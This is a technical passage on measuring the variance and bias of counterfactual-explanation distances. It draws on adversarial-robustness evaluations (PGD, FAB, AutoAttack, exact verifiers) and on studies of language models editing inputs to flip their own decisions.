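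For 11 of 12 networks that classify MNIST digits, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which means their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Such distances are skewed, with many small values and a few large ones.

Knowing the shape of the distance distribution gives much more precise estimates than the inequality does. In the earlier table, a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 allowed up to 41% of inputs to have distances of 0.4 or less. The share would be about 4.4% if the distances were log-normal and 11.5% if they were normal.

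Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images on these networks. They also found that an image that was hard to attack on one network was generally hard to attack on others. Some of the spread therefore comes from the images, although one network sometimes tolerated a much larger change than another.

A pooled variance can also hide differences between groups of inputs. Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared the distributions for different digits and found significant differences in most cases. In a lending classifier, a similar difference would mean that some groups of applicants are systematically closer to a changed decision.

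#### A small spread around a tiny distance

Le and Cao (2026) report a close practical counterpart to the last row of the table in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, then tried to verify each on 100 images, with a limit of five minutes per attempt. They measured distance as the largest change to any single pixel.

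| Change allowed | Average share of images verified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

A normal curve fitted to these three shares has a mean of about 0.0071 and a standard deviation of about 0.0012. The estimate is rough because it combines ten networks and counts timeouts as failures. Still, the estimated variance of the distances is extremely small, even though a barely visible change can fool these networks, all of which were about 99.4% accurate.

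The variation between seeds is large even though the networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. The narrow distribution of distances probably explains part of this variation. When most distances lie between 0.006 and 0.008, moving all of them by 0.001 changes the result for a large share of the images. Le and Cao also trained ten networks to detect frost in pictures of Mars. For those networks, the verified share fell more gradually, from 77.3% to 39.1% as the allowed change tripled from 0.0003 to 0.0009, and the standard deviation between seeds was at most 11.8 points.

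In a survey of 11 papers that report improvements in verified robustness without confidence intervals, the largest improvement was 9.85 points, which is less than the highest standard deviation between seeds on either dataset. A mean and variance measured on one trained classifier therefore shouldn't be attributed to its training method.

### How adversarial training changes the distances

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a classifier more robust. At each step, an attack searches for the most harmful change of size at most $\varepsilon$ to a training example, and training then adjusts the classifier to label the altered example correctly. When this works, the decision boundary is at least $\varepsilon$ away from most training examples.

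When the decision boundary is further away, refused applicants must change more to be approved. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) measured this effect in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, using three datasets about credit, income and bail. They trained logistic regression models and neural networks with adversarial training radii from 0 (ordinary training) to 0.3, and generated counterfactuals with several explainers, including the Wachter search, Growing Spheres and C-CHVAE. The L2 distance to the counterfactuals was always larger for the adversarially trained classifiers, and the gap widened significantly as the radius grew.

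They also derive bounds on the difference in cost. Their bound for the Wachter search on linear models relies on the formula that is missing a factor of $1/\lambda$, so the experiments are more reliable evidence than this bound.

Validity fell as the radius grew and averaged zero for radii above 0.2. The refused applicants may still have had routes to approval, because the explainers had a limited search budget, and Krishna and colleagues say that adversarial training makes the search require more computation. In a test of variance, these failed runs are again a problem, because they are likely to make the classifier's average distance and spread both look smaller than they are.

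#### Adapting the radius to each example

A single radius for every example may be the wrong target, because some examples really are close to another class. Adaptive adversarial training gives each example its own radius. One version increases an example's radius when the attack fails and reduces it when the attack succeeds. Another, called max-margin training, directly increases the distance between the boundary and correctly classified examples, especially the closest ones.

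In *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023) compared both versions of adaptive training with ordinary training and with training at fixed radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. They used an income dataset and two credit datasets, and ran three explainers on 1,000 refused inputs for each classifier. Both adaptive versions led to shorter counterfactual distances than fixed-radius training, and the distances under max-margin training were barely longer than under ordinary training. Max-margin training still made the classifiers more resistant to attack than ordinary training did, though fixed-radius training gave more resistance to attacks within the radius it was trained for.

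Hardy and colleagues call the max-margin result unintuitive, with good reason. If an explainer always found the nearest counterfactual, the size of the change it recommended to a refused applicant would equal her distance from the decision boundary, which is also the size of the change an attacker needs. As long as both changes are measured with the same distance, making her approval harder to obtain by attack would also make it harder to obtain by following the advice.

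The averages can still behave differently, for several reasons. The counterfactual distances cover only refused inputs, while the attack tests also cover accepted ones. The distances are measured in L2, whereas the attacks limit the largest change to any feature. The explainers' excess distance may also differ between classifiers.

A smaller spread can make a classifier more robust to small attacks even when the average boundary distance stays the same. In an invented example, three refused applicants have boundary distances of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30 before retraining and 0.12, 0.13 and 0.17 afterwards, so the average is 0.14 both times. An attacker who can make a change of 0.10 would succeed on two of the three before retraining and on none afterwards. However, the first applicant now has to change six times as much to be accepted.

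The full distribution of counterfactual distances is more informative than the average. Hardy and colleagues estimated it by recording the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded on each of 1,000 inputs. Fixed-radius training produced a sharp peak, with few inputs closer to the boundary than the training radius. Adaptive training produced a wider range of distances, and max-margin training produced a distribution close to that of ordinary training. The adaptive classifiers also preserved more of the counterfactuals that change no feature by more than 0.05. These distances come from an attack, so they may be too long.

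More recent verification results also show that training affects more than the mean. Bosman and colleagues studied adversarially trained networks on MNIST, small colour photographs and traffic signs. In most cases the verified distances improved significantly, and most of the distributions were no longer log-normal. Verification was often too slow on the photographs and traffic signs to give precise distributions.

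A narrow distribution of boundary distances can result from successful adversarial training, as in the sharp peaks, but it can also occur in networks with almost no robustness, as in the experiment by Le and Cao. Comparing variances before and after training is also risky if the distribution's shape has changed, because the same variance can then correspond to a different share of inputs close to the boundary.

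### Accidental changes to the input

An attacker looks for the worst possible change, but many input errors are accidental, such as typing mistakes or sensor noise. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that boundary distance is not a valid measure of robustness to such errors. They propose measuring the probability that a realistic error would leave the decision unchanged. To estimate it, one describes the likely errors as a probability distribution, uses it to generate many altered copies of the input, and counts how often the decision stays the same.

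Two inputs at the same distance from the boundary can differ in how often random errors change the classifier's decision, because the boundary has a different shape around each. Suppose both are 1.0 from the boundary, and random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of two features. If the boundary near the first input is a straight line, an error changes the decision 2.3% of the time. If the boundary around the second is a circle centred on the input, an error in any direction can cross it, and the decision changes 13.5% of the time. With ten features and a sphere instead of a circle, this rises to 95%, while the rate for a flat boundary stays at 2.3%. The variance of the two boundary distances is zero in every case, so it does not reflect these differences.

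Errors can also differ in direction, which matters even for a linear classifier. In the loan example, the applicant at $(1, 0.5)$ is 1.0 from a straight boundary. The table shows how often an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 would change the decision on her loan, depending on the error's direction.

| Direction of the error | Probability that the decision changes |
|---|---|
| Straight towards or away from the boundary | 2.3% |
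| Savings only | 0.6% |
| Income only | 0.04% |
| Parallel to the boundary | 0% |

Scher and Trügler tested how much this matters on two small datasets, one of iris flowers and one of radar measurements. They drew 10,000 random errors for each test input and compared the resulting probabilities with the distances to the nearest counterfactual. The two measures ranked some inputs differently. Their agreement depended on the assumed size of the errors and was incomplete even at the best size. The errors followed simple normal distributions chosen for illustration, so the results show that the measures can disagree but not how often they would in practice.

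The experiments also showed that extra distance stops mattering once an input is far enough from the boundary. With a straight boundary, accidental errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 have a 0.003% chance of changing the decision for an input at a distance of 2.0. Moving the input to 4.0 makes almost no practical difference to that risk, but it can greatly increase the variance of the boundary distances. When distances are skewed toward large values, the variance therefore depends heavily on the inputs whose decisions accidental errors are least likely to change.

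Boundary distance still works as a measure of *adversarial* robustness, since an attacker can choose the most harmful direction. But a bank worried about mistakes on application forms needs a different test, which requires a realistic description of those mistakes. Simple random sampling also becomes impractical with many features. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), which also measures the probability of a failure, partly solves this problem with adaptive multi-level splitting, a sampling method that reaches rare failures through a series of more common events.

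## When every run makes the same error

An explainer can return nearly the same distance on every run even when that distance is far too long. In this invented example, two explainers run many times on an applicant whose distance to the decision boundary is 1.0, and every counterfactual they return is valid.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.30 |
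| Variance | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Bias | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Mean squared error | 1.0025 | 0.13 |

The bias is the average excess distance. The mean squared error is the average squared gap between a run's distance $D$ and the boundary distance $b$, and it combines the variance with the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[(D-b)^2]=\operatorname{Var}(D)+(\mathbb{E}[D]-b)^2$$

The mean squared error is $0.0025+1.0^2=1.0025$ for A and $0.09+0.2^2=0.13$ for B. A's variance is 36 times smaller, but A is the worse estimator because its mean squared error is almost eight times B's. With its standard deviation of 0.05, A would be better than B only if its average overshoot were below 0.36.

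Repeating the search helps B much more than A. Since no valid counterfactual can be closer than 1.0, B's distances must be skewed. For example, the table would fit if 69% of B's runs found the nearest counterfactual and 31% returned one at a distance of 1.65. The shortest distance from five runs would then be the true minimum 99.7% of the time. If A's distances follow a normal distribution, even the shortest distance from 100 runs would be about 1.9.

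A constant error is easy to correct. If A overshot by 1.0 for every applicant, it would still rank them correctly, and the bank could subtract 1.0. But the overshoot is unlikely to be the same for everyone. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* that a heuristic (a search with no guarantee of finding the best answer) can give some people nearly minimal recommendations and others much more demanding ones than necessary.

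### How runs come to share an error

A method run with a fixed seed makes the same errors every time, and so does a deterministic heuristic, which makes no random choices. DeepFool, for example, treats the classifier as linear at the current point, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats this until the decision changes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point without moving back towards the input, so it usually goes further than necessary. Their attack, FAB, moves part of the way back to the input each time it crosses the boundary, then continues from there.

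Randomness doesn't prevent a shared error if the stopping rule is poor. The version of DiCE described earlier stops at the first valid counterfactual, so its runs can differ and still tend to overshoot.

An explainer might also store one typical accepted application and return it for every applicant. In the first loan example, the stored application could be $(3, 3)$. The applicant at $(1, 0.5)$ would get a distance of 3.2 in every run, more than three times her boundary distance of 1.0. The counterfactual would be valid and probably realistic, and the within-input variance would be zero.

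Returning the nearest training example is a less extreme version of this. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* compared that approach with MACE, its exact solver, on 500 refused inputs for each classifier. The table shows how much shorter MACE's L1 distances were on average.

| Classifier | Adult | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 81% | 96% | 5% |
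| Random forest | 82% | 97% | 6% |
| Logistic regression | 93% | 82% | 6% |
| Neural network | 93% | 96% | 3% |

On the Adult dataset, the nearest training example was on average more than five times as far away as necessary. The gap on COMPAS was small, probably because COMPAS has few features, so its records cover most of the possible combinations. How far this kind of search overshoots therefore depends on the data, but the variance between runs is zero in all twelve cases.

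### Random restarts and misleading gradients

Gradient-based searches can go wrong in the same way from many starting points. Researchers who attack classifiers to test their robustness have studied this closely.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack that changes an image in small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's error, without exceeding a fixed limit. In the CIFAR-10 tests that follow, the limit is 8 on a colour scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Testers often restart PGD from several random points near the image and take agreement between the restarts as a sign that the attack has converged.

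Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, applied this reasoning to their most robust classifier. Across 20 restarts on randomly chosen images, the final values of the loss that PGD optimises were "tightly clustered". They inferred that PGD had probably come close to the best possible attack.

PGD gave a robust accuracy of 61.1%. MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, reduced it to 56.3%, so at least one in thirteen of the images that had withstood PGD was vulnerable. Uesato and colleagues plotted some of the images on which only MultiTargeted succeeded. The restarts disagreed on two of them, a warning sign, but agreed on the others and were still wrong.

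Adding restarts didn't help. PGD with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps was slightly weaker than PGD with 20 restarts of 200 steps, although it took 25 times as many steps in total.

When restarts agreed on this classifier, the result was usually correct. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports much larger errors on four classifiers trained to resist attacks. PGD with 100 restarts gave robust accuracies of 56% to 71%, but a new attack designed for the problem reduced them to 39–45%.

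The problem comes from the attack's objective. An attack succeeds when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one, so many attacks are designed to increase the difference between the two scores. The gradient of this difference has two parts, one that raises the wrong class's score and one that lowers the correct class's. If one part is much larger, it determines the direction of the attack, even when the other part points towards a nearby adversarial example.

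Ma and colleagues illustrate this with an input at 0 that the attack can move anywhere between −2 and 2. The combined gradient moves the input to 2, where the classifier is still correct, although moving it towards −2 would have changed the decision. Their new attack follows each part of the gradient separately before combining them.

One cause of such gradients is label smoothing, which trains the classifier to be less than fully confident in the correct class. Ma and colleagues trained a network without any defence, and PGD correctly gave it a robust accuracy of 0%. When they added label smoothing, PGD gave 10.9%, while the new attack still gave 0%. A change in training could similarly lengthen the distances that a gradient-based explainer returns without moving the boundary further away.

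These are cases of gradient masking, in which the gradient near the input doesn't point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. In an extreme case from Croce and Hein, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 90.2% for one network at each of two step sizes. When they divided all the network's scores by a million, which doesn't change any of its decisions, PGD's results fell to 12.9% and 2.5%. FAB gave 0.3% without any rescaling.

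The original scores were so large that the gradient PGD uses was too small for the computer to represent, so the attack got stuck. An explainer that follows the gradient of a predicted probability can get stuck for the same reason when that probability is extremely close to 0 or 1.

#### What evaluators do now

Evaluators now often use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes FAB and one attack that uses no gradients, but it can still fail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that adds random noise to an image and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack gave an average robust accuracy of 61.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced it to 10.9%, so AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness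 by at least 50.9 points, more than 20 times the standard deviation of its results.

The adapted attacks used only known techniques. Zhang and colleagues used a simple average of the predictions in place of the defence's rule for combining them, attacked this easier version, and tried the resulting images on the original defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws of the noise. They conclude that evaluators can't rely on a standard set of attacks and have to adapt the attack to the classifier.

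They also tested the original evaluation with planted adversarial examples. They retrained the classifier's last layer so that every input had a nearby adversarial example, then checked whether the attack found it. The original attack found only 60% of them. The same test would work for an explainer. If every run returned a distance of 1.5 despite a planted counterfactual at 0.5, the average excess would be at least 1.0.

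The opposite mistake occurred in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' own attack, where an error allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. They now save the altered images and use a separate program to check them against the original classifier. Researchers testing counterfactuals should do the same, since a programming error can produce the same wrong distance on every run.

### Checking distances against a reference

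Detecting a shared error requires a reference distance that doesn't depend on the search being tested. The best references are exact, while weaker ones only show that a shorter distance exists.

#### A linear classifier

The boundary distance of a linear classifier has a formula for every common distance measure. For an $L_p$ distance, Croce and Hein give it as

$$b=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

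For the first loan applicant, this gives the same L1 and L2 distances as before. Measured as the largest change to any one feature, the distance is $5/(3+4)\approx 0.71$. The formula assumes that features can take any value, so the test has to either leave out limits such as a minimum age or solve the problem with them included.

This is an easy test for an explainer, but not every method passes it. In the MACE experiments, MACE's L1 distances were shorter than those of Actionable Recourse, a method designed specifically for linear classifiers, by 5% on Adult, 10% on COMPAS and 42% on Credit. These figures cover only the inputs for which Actionable Recourse returned a plausible counterfactual (18% of inputs on Adult).

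The test's main weakness is that passing it is only weak evidence of how an explainer will perform on complex classifiers. A linear classifier's gradient points in the same direction everywhere, so an explainer that passes could still follow misleading gradients on a neural network. But failing the test is good evidence that something is wrong with the search or its settings.

#### An exact solver or verifier

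An exact solver can provide a reference distance for more complex classifiers. MACE scales distances so that the largest possible one is 1, then checks whether any counterfactual lies within 0.5 of the input. If so, the minimum distance is between 0 and 0.5; otherwise it is between 0.5 and 1. Each check halves the range, so ten checks narrow it to less than 0.001. The solver also proves that no counterfactual is closer than the lower end of the range.

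The tolerance has to be small compared with the distances. For random forests on the Credit data, MACE's L1 distances averaged 39% of the distance to the nearest training example at a tolerance of 0.001, and 3% at 0.00001. Most of the distance at 0.001 was therefore excess, even though the solver's guarantee held.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used the same halving procedure to check the Carlini–Wagner attack. They trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, one of them with adversarial training, and tried to turn ten images into each of the nine other digits. When they measured distance as the largest change to any pixel, the proven minimum was on average about 12% shorter than the attack's distance in the searches the verifier finished. Under L1 distance, it was about 6% shorter for the adversarially trained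 network, and too few searches finished on the other network for a useful comparison.

Many errors were much larger than the averages, with the minimum 30% or 40% shorter than the distance the attack found. If the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly for others. For one image of a 9, the minima were between 21% and 47% shorter than the attack's distances.

Carlini and colleagues explain that in the worst cases the gradient first led away from the nearest adversarial example. Starting from a random point nearby didn't help much, but gradient descent found the known minimum when they first took a small step towards it. A test of within-input variance would probably have missed these errors, because random starts kept leading to poor results.

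The verifier also ran out of time on many cases. For the ordinary network, with distance measured as the largest pixel change, it finished only 38 of 90 searches. The attack's average distance was 0.042 on those 38 and 0.063 on all 90, so the proven results came mainly from images near the boundary. The average gap for the other images could be larger or smaller.

Exact solutions are now practical for realistically sized tree ensembles, such as random forests. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, developed an exact method partly because heuristic results depend on where the search starts. According to *Counterfactual Maps* (2026), four heuristics either overestimated the minimum distance by factors of up to 4.8 or often failed to find a counterfactual that existed. Khouna and colleagues cite errors of more than a factor of ten.

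A new solver from Khouna and colleagues is faster because trees only compare features with fixed thresholds. All values between two neighbouring thresholds give the same decision, so the solver has to search only a finite number of intervals. Its median time per counterfactual ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets, for forests of 100 trees, each up to five levels deep. A bank that uses such a forest could check hundreds of applicants in an hour.

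The solver has to follow the same rules as the explainer. On one dataset, only 18% of the nearest counterfactuals were plausible by Khouna and colleagues' standard. If an explainer returns only plausible counterfactuals, comparing it with an unrestricted minimum would count the extra distance needed for plausibility as an error. Adding the plausibility rule raised the solver's median times to between 9 and 43 seconds.

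A solver that runs out of time can still be useful if it reports the range it has found for the boundary distance. Suppose it stops after showing that this distance is between 0.9 and 1.1. If method A has an average distance of 2.0, its average excess must be between 0.9 and 1.1, which is precise enough to reject the method.

#### The best distance from several methods

For large neural networks, the best available reference is often the shortest distance that any of several methods has found. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) used this reference for each image in *AttackBench*, where they compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and limited how many times each attack could query the classifier.

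They then score each attack by how close it comes to this standard. If $d$ is an attack's distance on an image, $d^*$ the best-known distance and $\varepsilon_0$ the largest best-known distance, the score over correctly classified images amounts to

$$\frac{\varepsilon_0-\operatorname{mean}\big(\min(d,\varepsilon_0)\big)}{\varepsilon_0-\operatorname{mean}(d^*)}$$

Suppose that the best-known distances for three images are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and that an attack returns 1.2, 2.0 and 3.0. The last distance is capped at $\varepsilon_0 = 2$, so the score is $(2-1.73)/(2-1.5)\approx 0.53$. An attack that always matched the best-known distance would score 1. A failed search also counts as $\varepsilon_0$, so dropping failures can't improve the score. However, the cap hides how large the worst overshoots are.

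Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack gave inconsistent results. Many implementations return the last point of the search even if an earlier one was closer. AttackBench corrects this by keeping the closest point. Doing the same for an explainer takes almost no extra work.

The methods need to search in different ways, because similar ones can share an error. Ma and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs instead of computing it. Its success rate was within about three points of PGD's on the four defended classifiers, because both methods optimised the same misleading objective. When the team changed SPSA's objective in the same way as in their new attack, its success rate rose by 11 to 17 points on the three classifiers they retested.

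Even when strong sets of attacks agree on many classifiers, one of them can be wrong on another. Ma and colleagues tested 17 defended classifiers and found that AutoAttack and their own set of four attacks gave robust accuracies within half a point of each other. AutoAttack was later wrong by more than 50 points on the defence that Zhang and colleagues tested.

A best-known distance can therefore prove that an explainer overshoots, but not that it has found the minimum. In the example at the start of this section, one run of the inconsistent method B that returned 1.0 would prove that the consistent method A overshoots by at least 1.0 on average.

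#### A larger search budget

Giving the same explainer more time, samples or restarts is the easiest check, but also the weakest. It works best when the search stopped too early or covered too little of the space. When Croce and Hein increased FAB's restarts from 10 to 100, the average robust accuracy under L1 distance fell from 33.3% to 29.5%, so the first figure had overestimated robustness by at least 3.8 points.

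If the extra budget changes nothing, the search may have found the minimum, or it may be repeating the same error. On one classifier tested by Ma and colleagues, PGD gave 72.5% with its usual settings and 70.7% with 100 restarts of 400 steps, while their new attack gave 45.1%. For each of the four classifiers, they also drew 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, and found no adversarial examples. For a deterministic explainer such as NICE, extra runs can't reveal anything, so one of the other checks is necessary.

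## Repeated generations from language models

A language model can be both the classifier and the explainer. When it edits an input to change its own decision, it produces a self-generated counterfactual. If it is run again, it may produce a different edit or classify the same edit differently. The variance of the distances can therefore come from the classifier as well as the explainer, even without retraining.

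### How the test works

The test has three steps. First, the model answers a question about a description, such as whether the person described earns more than $50,000. Next, in the same conversation, the tester asks the model to revise the description so that it would give the opposite answer. Finally, the tester gives the model the revised description in a new conversation. The counterfactual is valid if the model now gives the opposite answer.

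The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random. The temperature $T$ adjusts the probabilities by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.69 and 0.31. At a temperature of 0, "yes" is certain, although *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that this holds only in theory.

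The last step needs a new conversation because the earlier messages can affect the answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) checked the edits of seven models on six datasets, both with and without the earlier messages. One task was to revise a school maths problem so that the model's answer would be a given number. Of the problems revised by Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), 86% produced the target answer when the earlier messages were still there, but none did in a new conversation. Those messages contained the target number, which probably explains much of the difference.

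The earlier messages can also lower validity. On hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, the validity of Llama 3.3 70B's edits fell from 90% to 77% when those messages were present. Because the direction of the effect varies, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

### Overshooting and falling short

Mayne and colleagues found exact boundary distances in three tasks by classifying every possible input. The models predicted income from age and education, heart disease from four patient details, and, from a house's size and numbers of rooms and floors, whether it cost more than $1.5 million. A template turned each combination of values into text.

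With a stored decision for every combination, they could look up whether an edit was valid. They could also find the nearest counterfactual by comparing the original input with every combination that had the target decision. They measured distance with Gower's distance, which for numerical features is the average change as a share of each feature's range:

$$d(z,z')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{\max(z_k)-\min(z_k)}$$

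Here $p$ is the number of features. The "ED" column in their tables is the excess distance, averaged over valid counterfactuals only. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues use "ED" for edit distance, so the two columns aren't comparable.

Mayne and colleagues used two prompts. In the unconstrained prompt, they asked only for a change that would flip the decision. In the minimal prompt, they asked for the smallest such change and explained how to calculate the distance. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on the income task.

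| Prompt | Temperature | Validity | Mean excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0 | 99.47% | 0.1505 |
| Unconstrained | 1.0 | 99.69% | 0.1520 |
| Minimal | 0 | 51.51% | 0.0256 |
| Minimal | 1.0 | 48.8% | 0.0255 |

Ages ranged from 17 to 96, so an excess of 0.1520 is equivalent to changing the person's age by 24 years more than necessary, and an excess of 0.0255 to about 4 years. But the minimal prompt's average leaves out the half of the edits that failed, and the successful ones may have come mainly from inputs near the boundary.

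The other models showed the same trade-off. At temperature 0 (except for o3, which only runs at 1), average validity on the income task fell from 97% with the unconstrained prompt to 36% with the minimal one. Across all three tasks, the models found a nearest counterfactual in 2.9% of cases with the unconstrained prompt and 14.9% with the minimal one. Rewording each prompt twenty ways made little difference to Llama 3.3 70B's results on house prices.

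#### What this implies for variance

These results come from one edit per input, so they don't measure within-input variance, but they show two ways it could be misleadingly small. One is that a model may consistently overshoot. When o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of rooms and floors. If it returned that house on every run for some input, the variance for that input would be zero.

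The other case is a model whose edits come close to the boundary but often fail to cross it. Suppose an input is 0.10 from the boundary and four runs return edits in the right direction, at distances of 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.12. Only the last two cross the boundary and are valid. The standard deviation of their distances is just 0.005, although the explainer failed half the time.

A validity of 48.8% could mean that the model succeeds on every run for about half of the inputs and never for the rest, or that it succeeds on about half of the runs for every input. Only repeated runs can distinguish these cases. Mayne and colleagues report that the cautious edits worked mainly when the input was already near the boundary, which suggests that much of the variation is between inputs.

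#### Why the models miss the boundary

The reasoning models picked the nearest of four candidates correctly in 98% to 100% of trials, so difficulty with the distance calculation doesn't explain the failures of the strongest models. But in 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces, Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt to predict the model's own decision on the edited input. Telling the model to make this prediction raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the mean excess rose from 0.025 to 0.033.

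Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, have since achieved better results by training models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. However, judging a proposed edit is easier than finding the smallest edit that changes the behaviour.

In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce better edits. They sampled ten edits per input, scored each on whether it changed the decision and how much text it altered, and trained the model to prefer the best edit to the worst. Across four models and seven languages, validity rose by a relative 12.55%, and the edits stayed slightly closer in meaning to the original.

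The trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found is therefore not fixed. But Wang and colleagues didn't know the nearest counterfactuals, so their results don't show how much excess distance remained. The training also changed the classifier, so distances before and after training are measured to different decision boundaries.

### What temperature changes

Changing GPT-4.1's temperature from 0 to 1.0 hardly affected the averages. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues compared temperatures of 0 and 0.5 and also found that validity usually changed little, but there were large exceptions. For example, Gemma 2 27B's validity rose from 23% to 73% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

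The edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. With the unconstrained prompt, 39 combinations of model and dataset had valid counterfactuals at both temperatures. The average edit distance was higher at a temperature of 0.5 in 25 of them, lower in 10 and the same in 4. A higher temperature therefore tended to produce slightly larger edits, but these averages don't show how much the edits varied between runs.

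The experiments by Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring this. On an English topic-classification task, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 affected how varied the edits were more than how often they changed the decision. Qwen3-4B's average number of different edits in ten attempts rose from 3.8 to 6.5, while the share of edits that changed the decision stayed at 89.8%. For Gemma3-4B, the number of different edits rose from 7.0 to 9.0, and the share that changed the decision fell from 62.0% to 57.8%.

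Low variety could even be a sign of failure. At a temperature of 1.1, Qwen3-4B gave an average of 8.1 different edits out of ten on inputs where at least one worked, but only 4.5 where all ten failed. Identical edits have identical distances, so the distances probably varied less on the inputs the model couldn't explain. For the Gemma models, the difference in variety was small.

Like fixing a random seed, setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the visible variance without making the explanation any better.

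### Whether larger models do better

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. They call a counterfactual faithful if it changes the model's own decision, which is the same as validity when there are two classes. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of counterfactuals that were faithful. On film reviews with the basic prompt, this share rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest.

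Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to do better, but their results are mixed. With the unconstrained prompt at temperature 0, the larger Llama model had higher validity than the smaller one on all six datasets, while the Mistral and Gemma models showed no consistent pattern.

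The range of model sizes could explain part of the disagreement. Much of the improvement Kalyvas and colleagues found came from models too small to do the task well. From 32 to 72 billion parameters, Qwen's rate on film reviews rose only from 92% to 94% with the basic prompt, and it fell slightly on the sentence task. Mayne and colleagues tested no model known to be smaller than 27 billion parameters.

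The tasks also differ in difficulty. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" is an obvious way to make a review positive, and the edit can go well past the decision boundary without anyone noticing. It is much harder to know the exact age at which a model's income prediction changes.

The same model can give different results even on similar tasks. In both 2025 studies, Llama 3.3 70B, run at temperature 0, predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. When it was not told to make small changes, its edits were valid in 100% of cases in the version with two features, but in only 67% in the version with longer descriptions that included occupation. The valid edits to the longer descriptions changed only about 9% of the text on average, so the failures in that version may also have come from changing too little.

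In all three studies, a model's edit often failed to change that model's decision, and the failure rate depended heavily on the task. The studies don't establish how much model size matters for the newest models, because even the 2026 study used models released in 2024. That study also ran every model at temperature 0 with sampling disabled, so it didn't measure variance between runs.

### Edit distance and embedding distance

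Ordinary text has no natural unit of distance like years or dollars. Edit distance counts changes to the characters or words. Embedding distance uses a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how much the two lists differ in direction. Replacing "good" with "bad" is a small edit that changes the meaning a lot, while a paraphrase can change many words but little of the meaning.

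The two measures can rank explainers differently. Kalyvas and colleagues compared the basic prompt with one in which they first asked the model which words caused its decision. For Llama 3.1 8B on the sentence task, the second prompt reduced the average edit distance from 0.240 to 0.198 but increased the average embedding distance from 0.234 to 0.279.

The variance of counterfactual distances can differ between word-level edit distance and embedding distance. For example, a model might change "The service was good" to "The service was poor" in one run and to "The service was free" in another. Both edits replace one word, so the edit distances have a variance of zero, but the embedding distances will probably differ. A test should report the variance under both measures and name the embedding model, since another model would give different distances.

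### Randomness in the decision

At a temperature above 0, the model may classify the same text differently from one run to the next. Its decision is then better described by a probability, and the decision boundary is where the two classes are equally likely. A minimal counterfactual lies close to that boundary, where checking the model's classification only once is least reliable.

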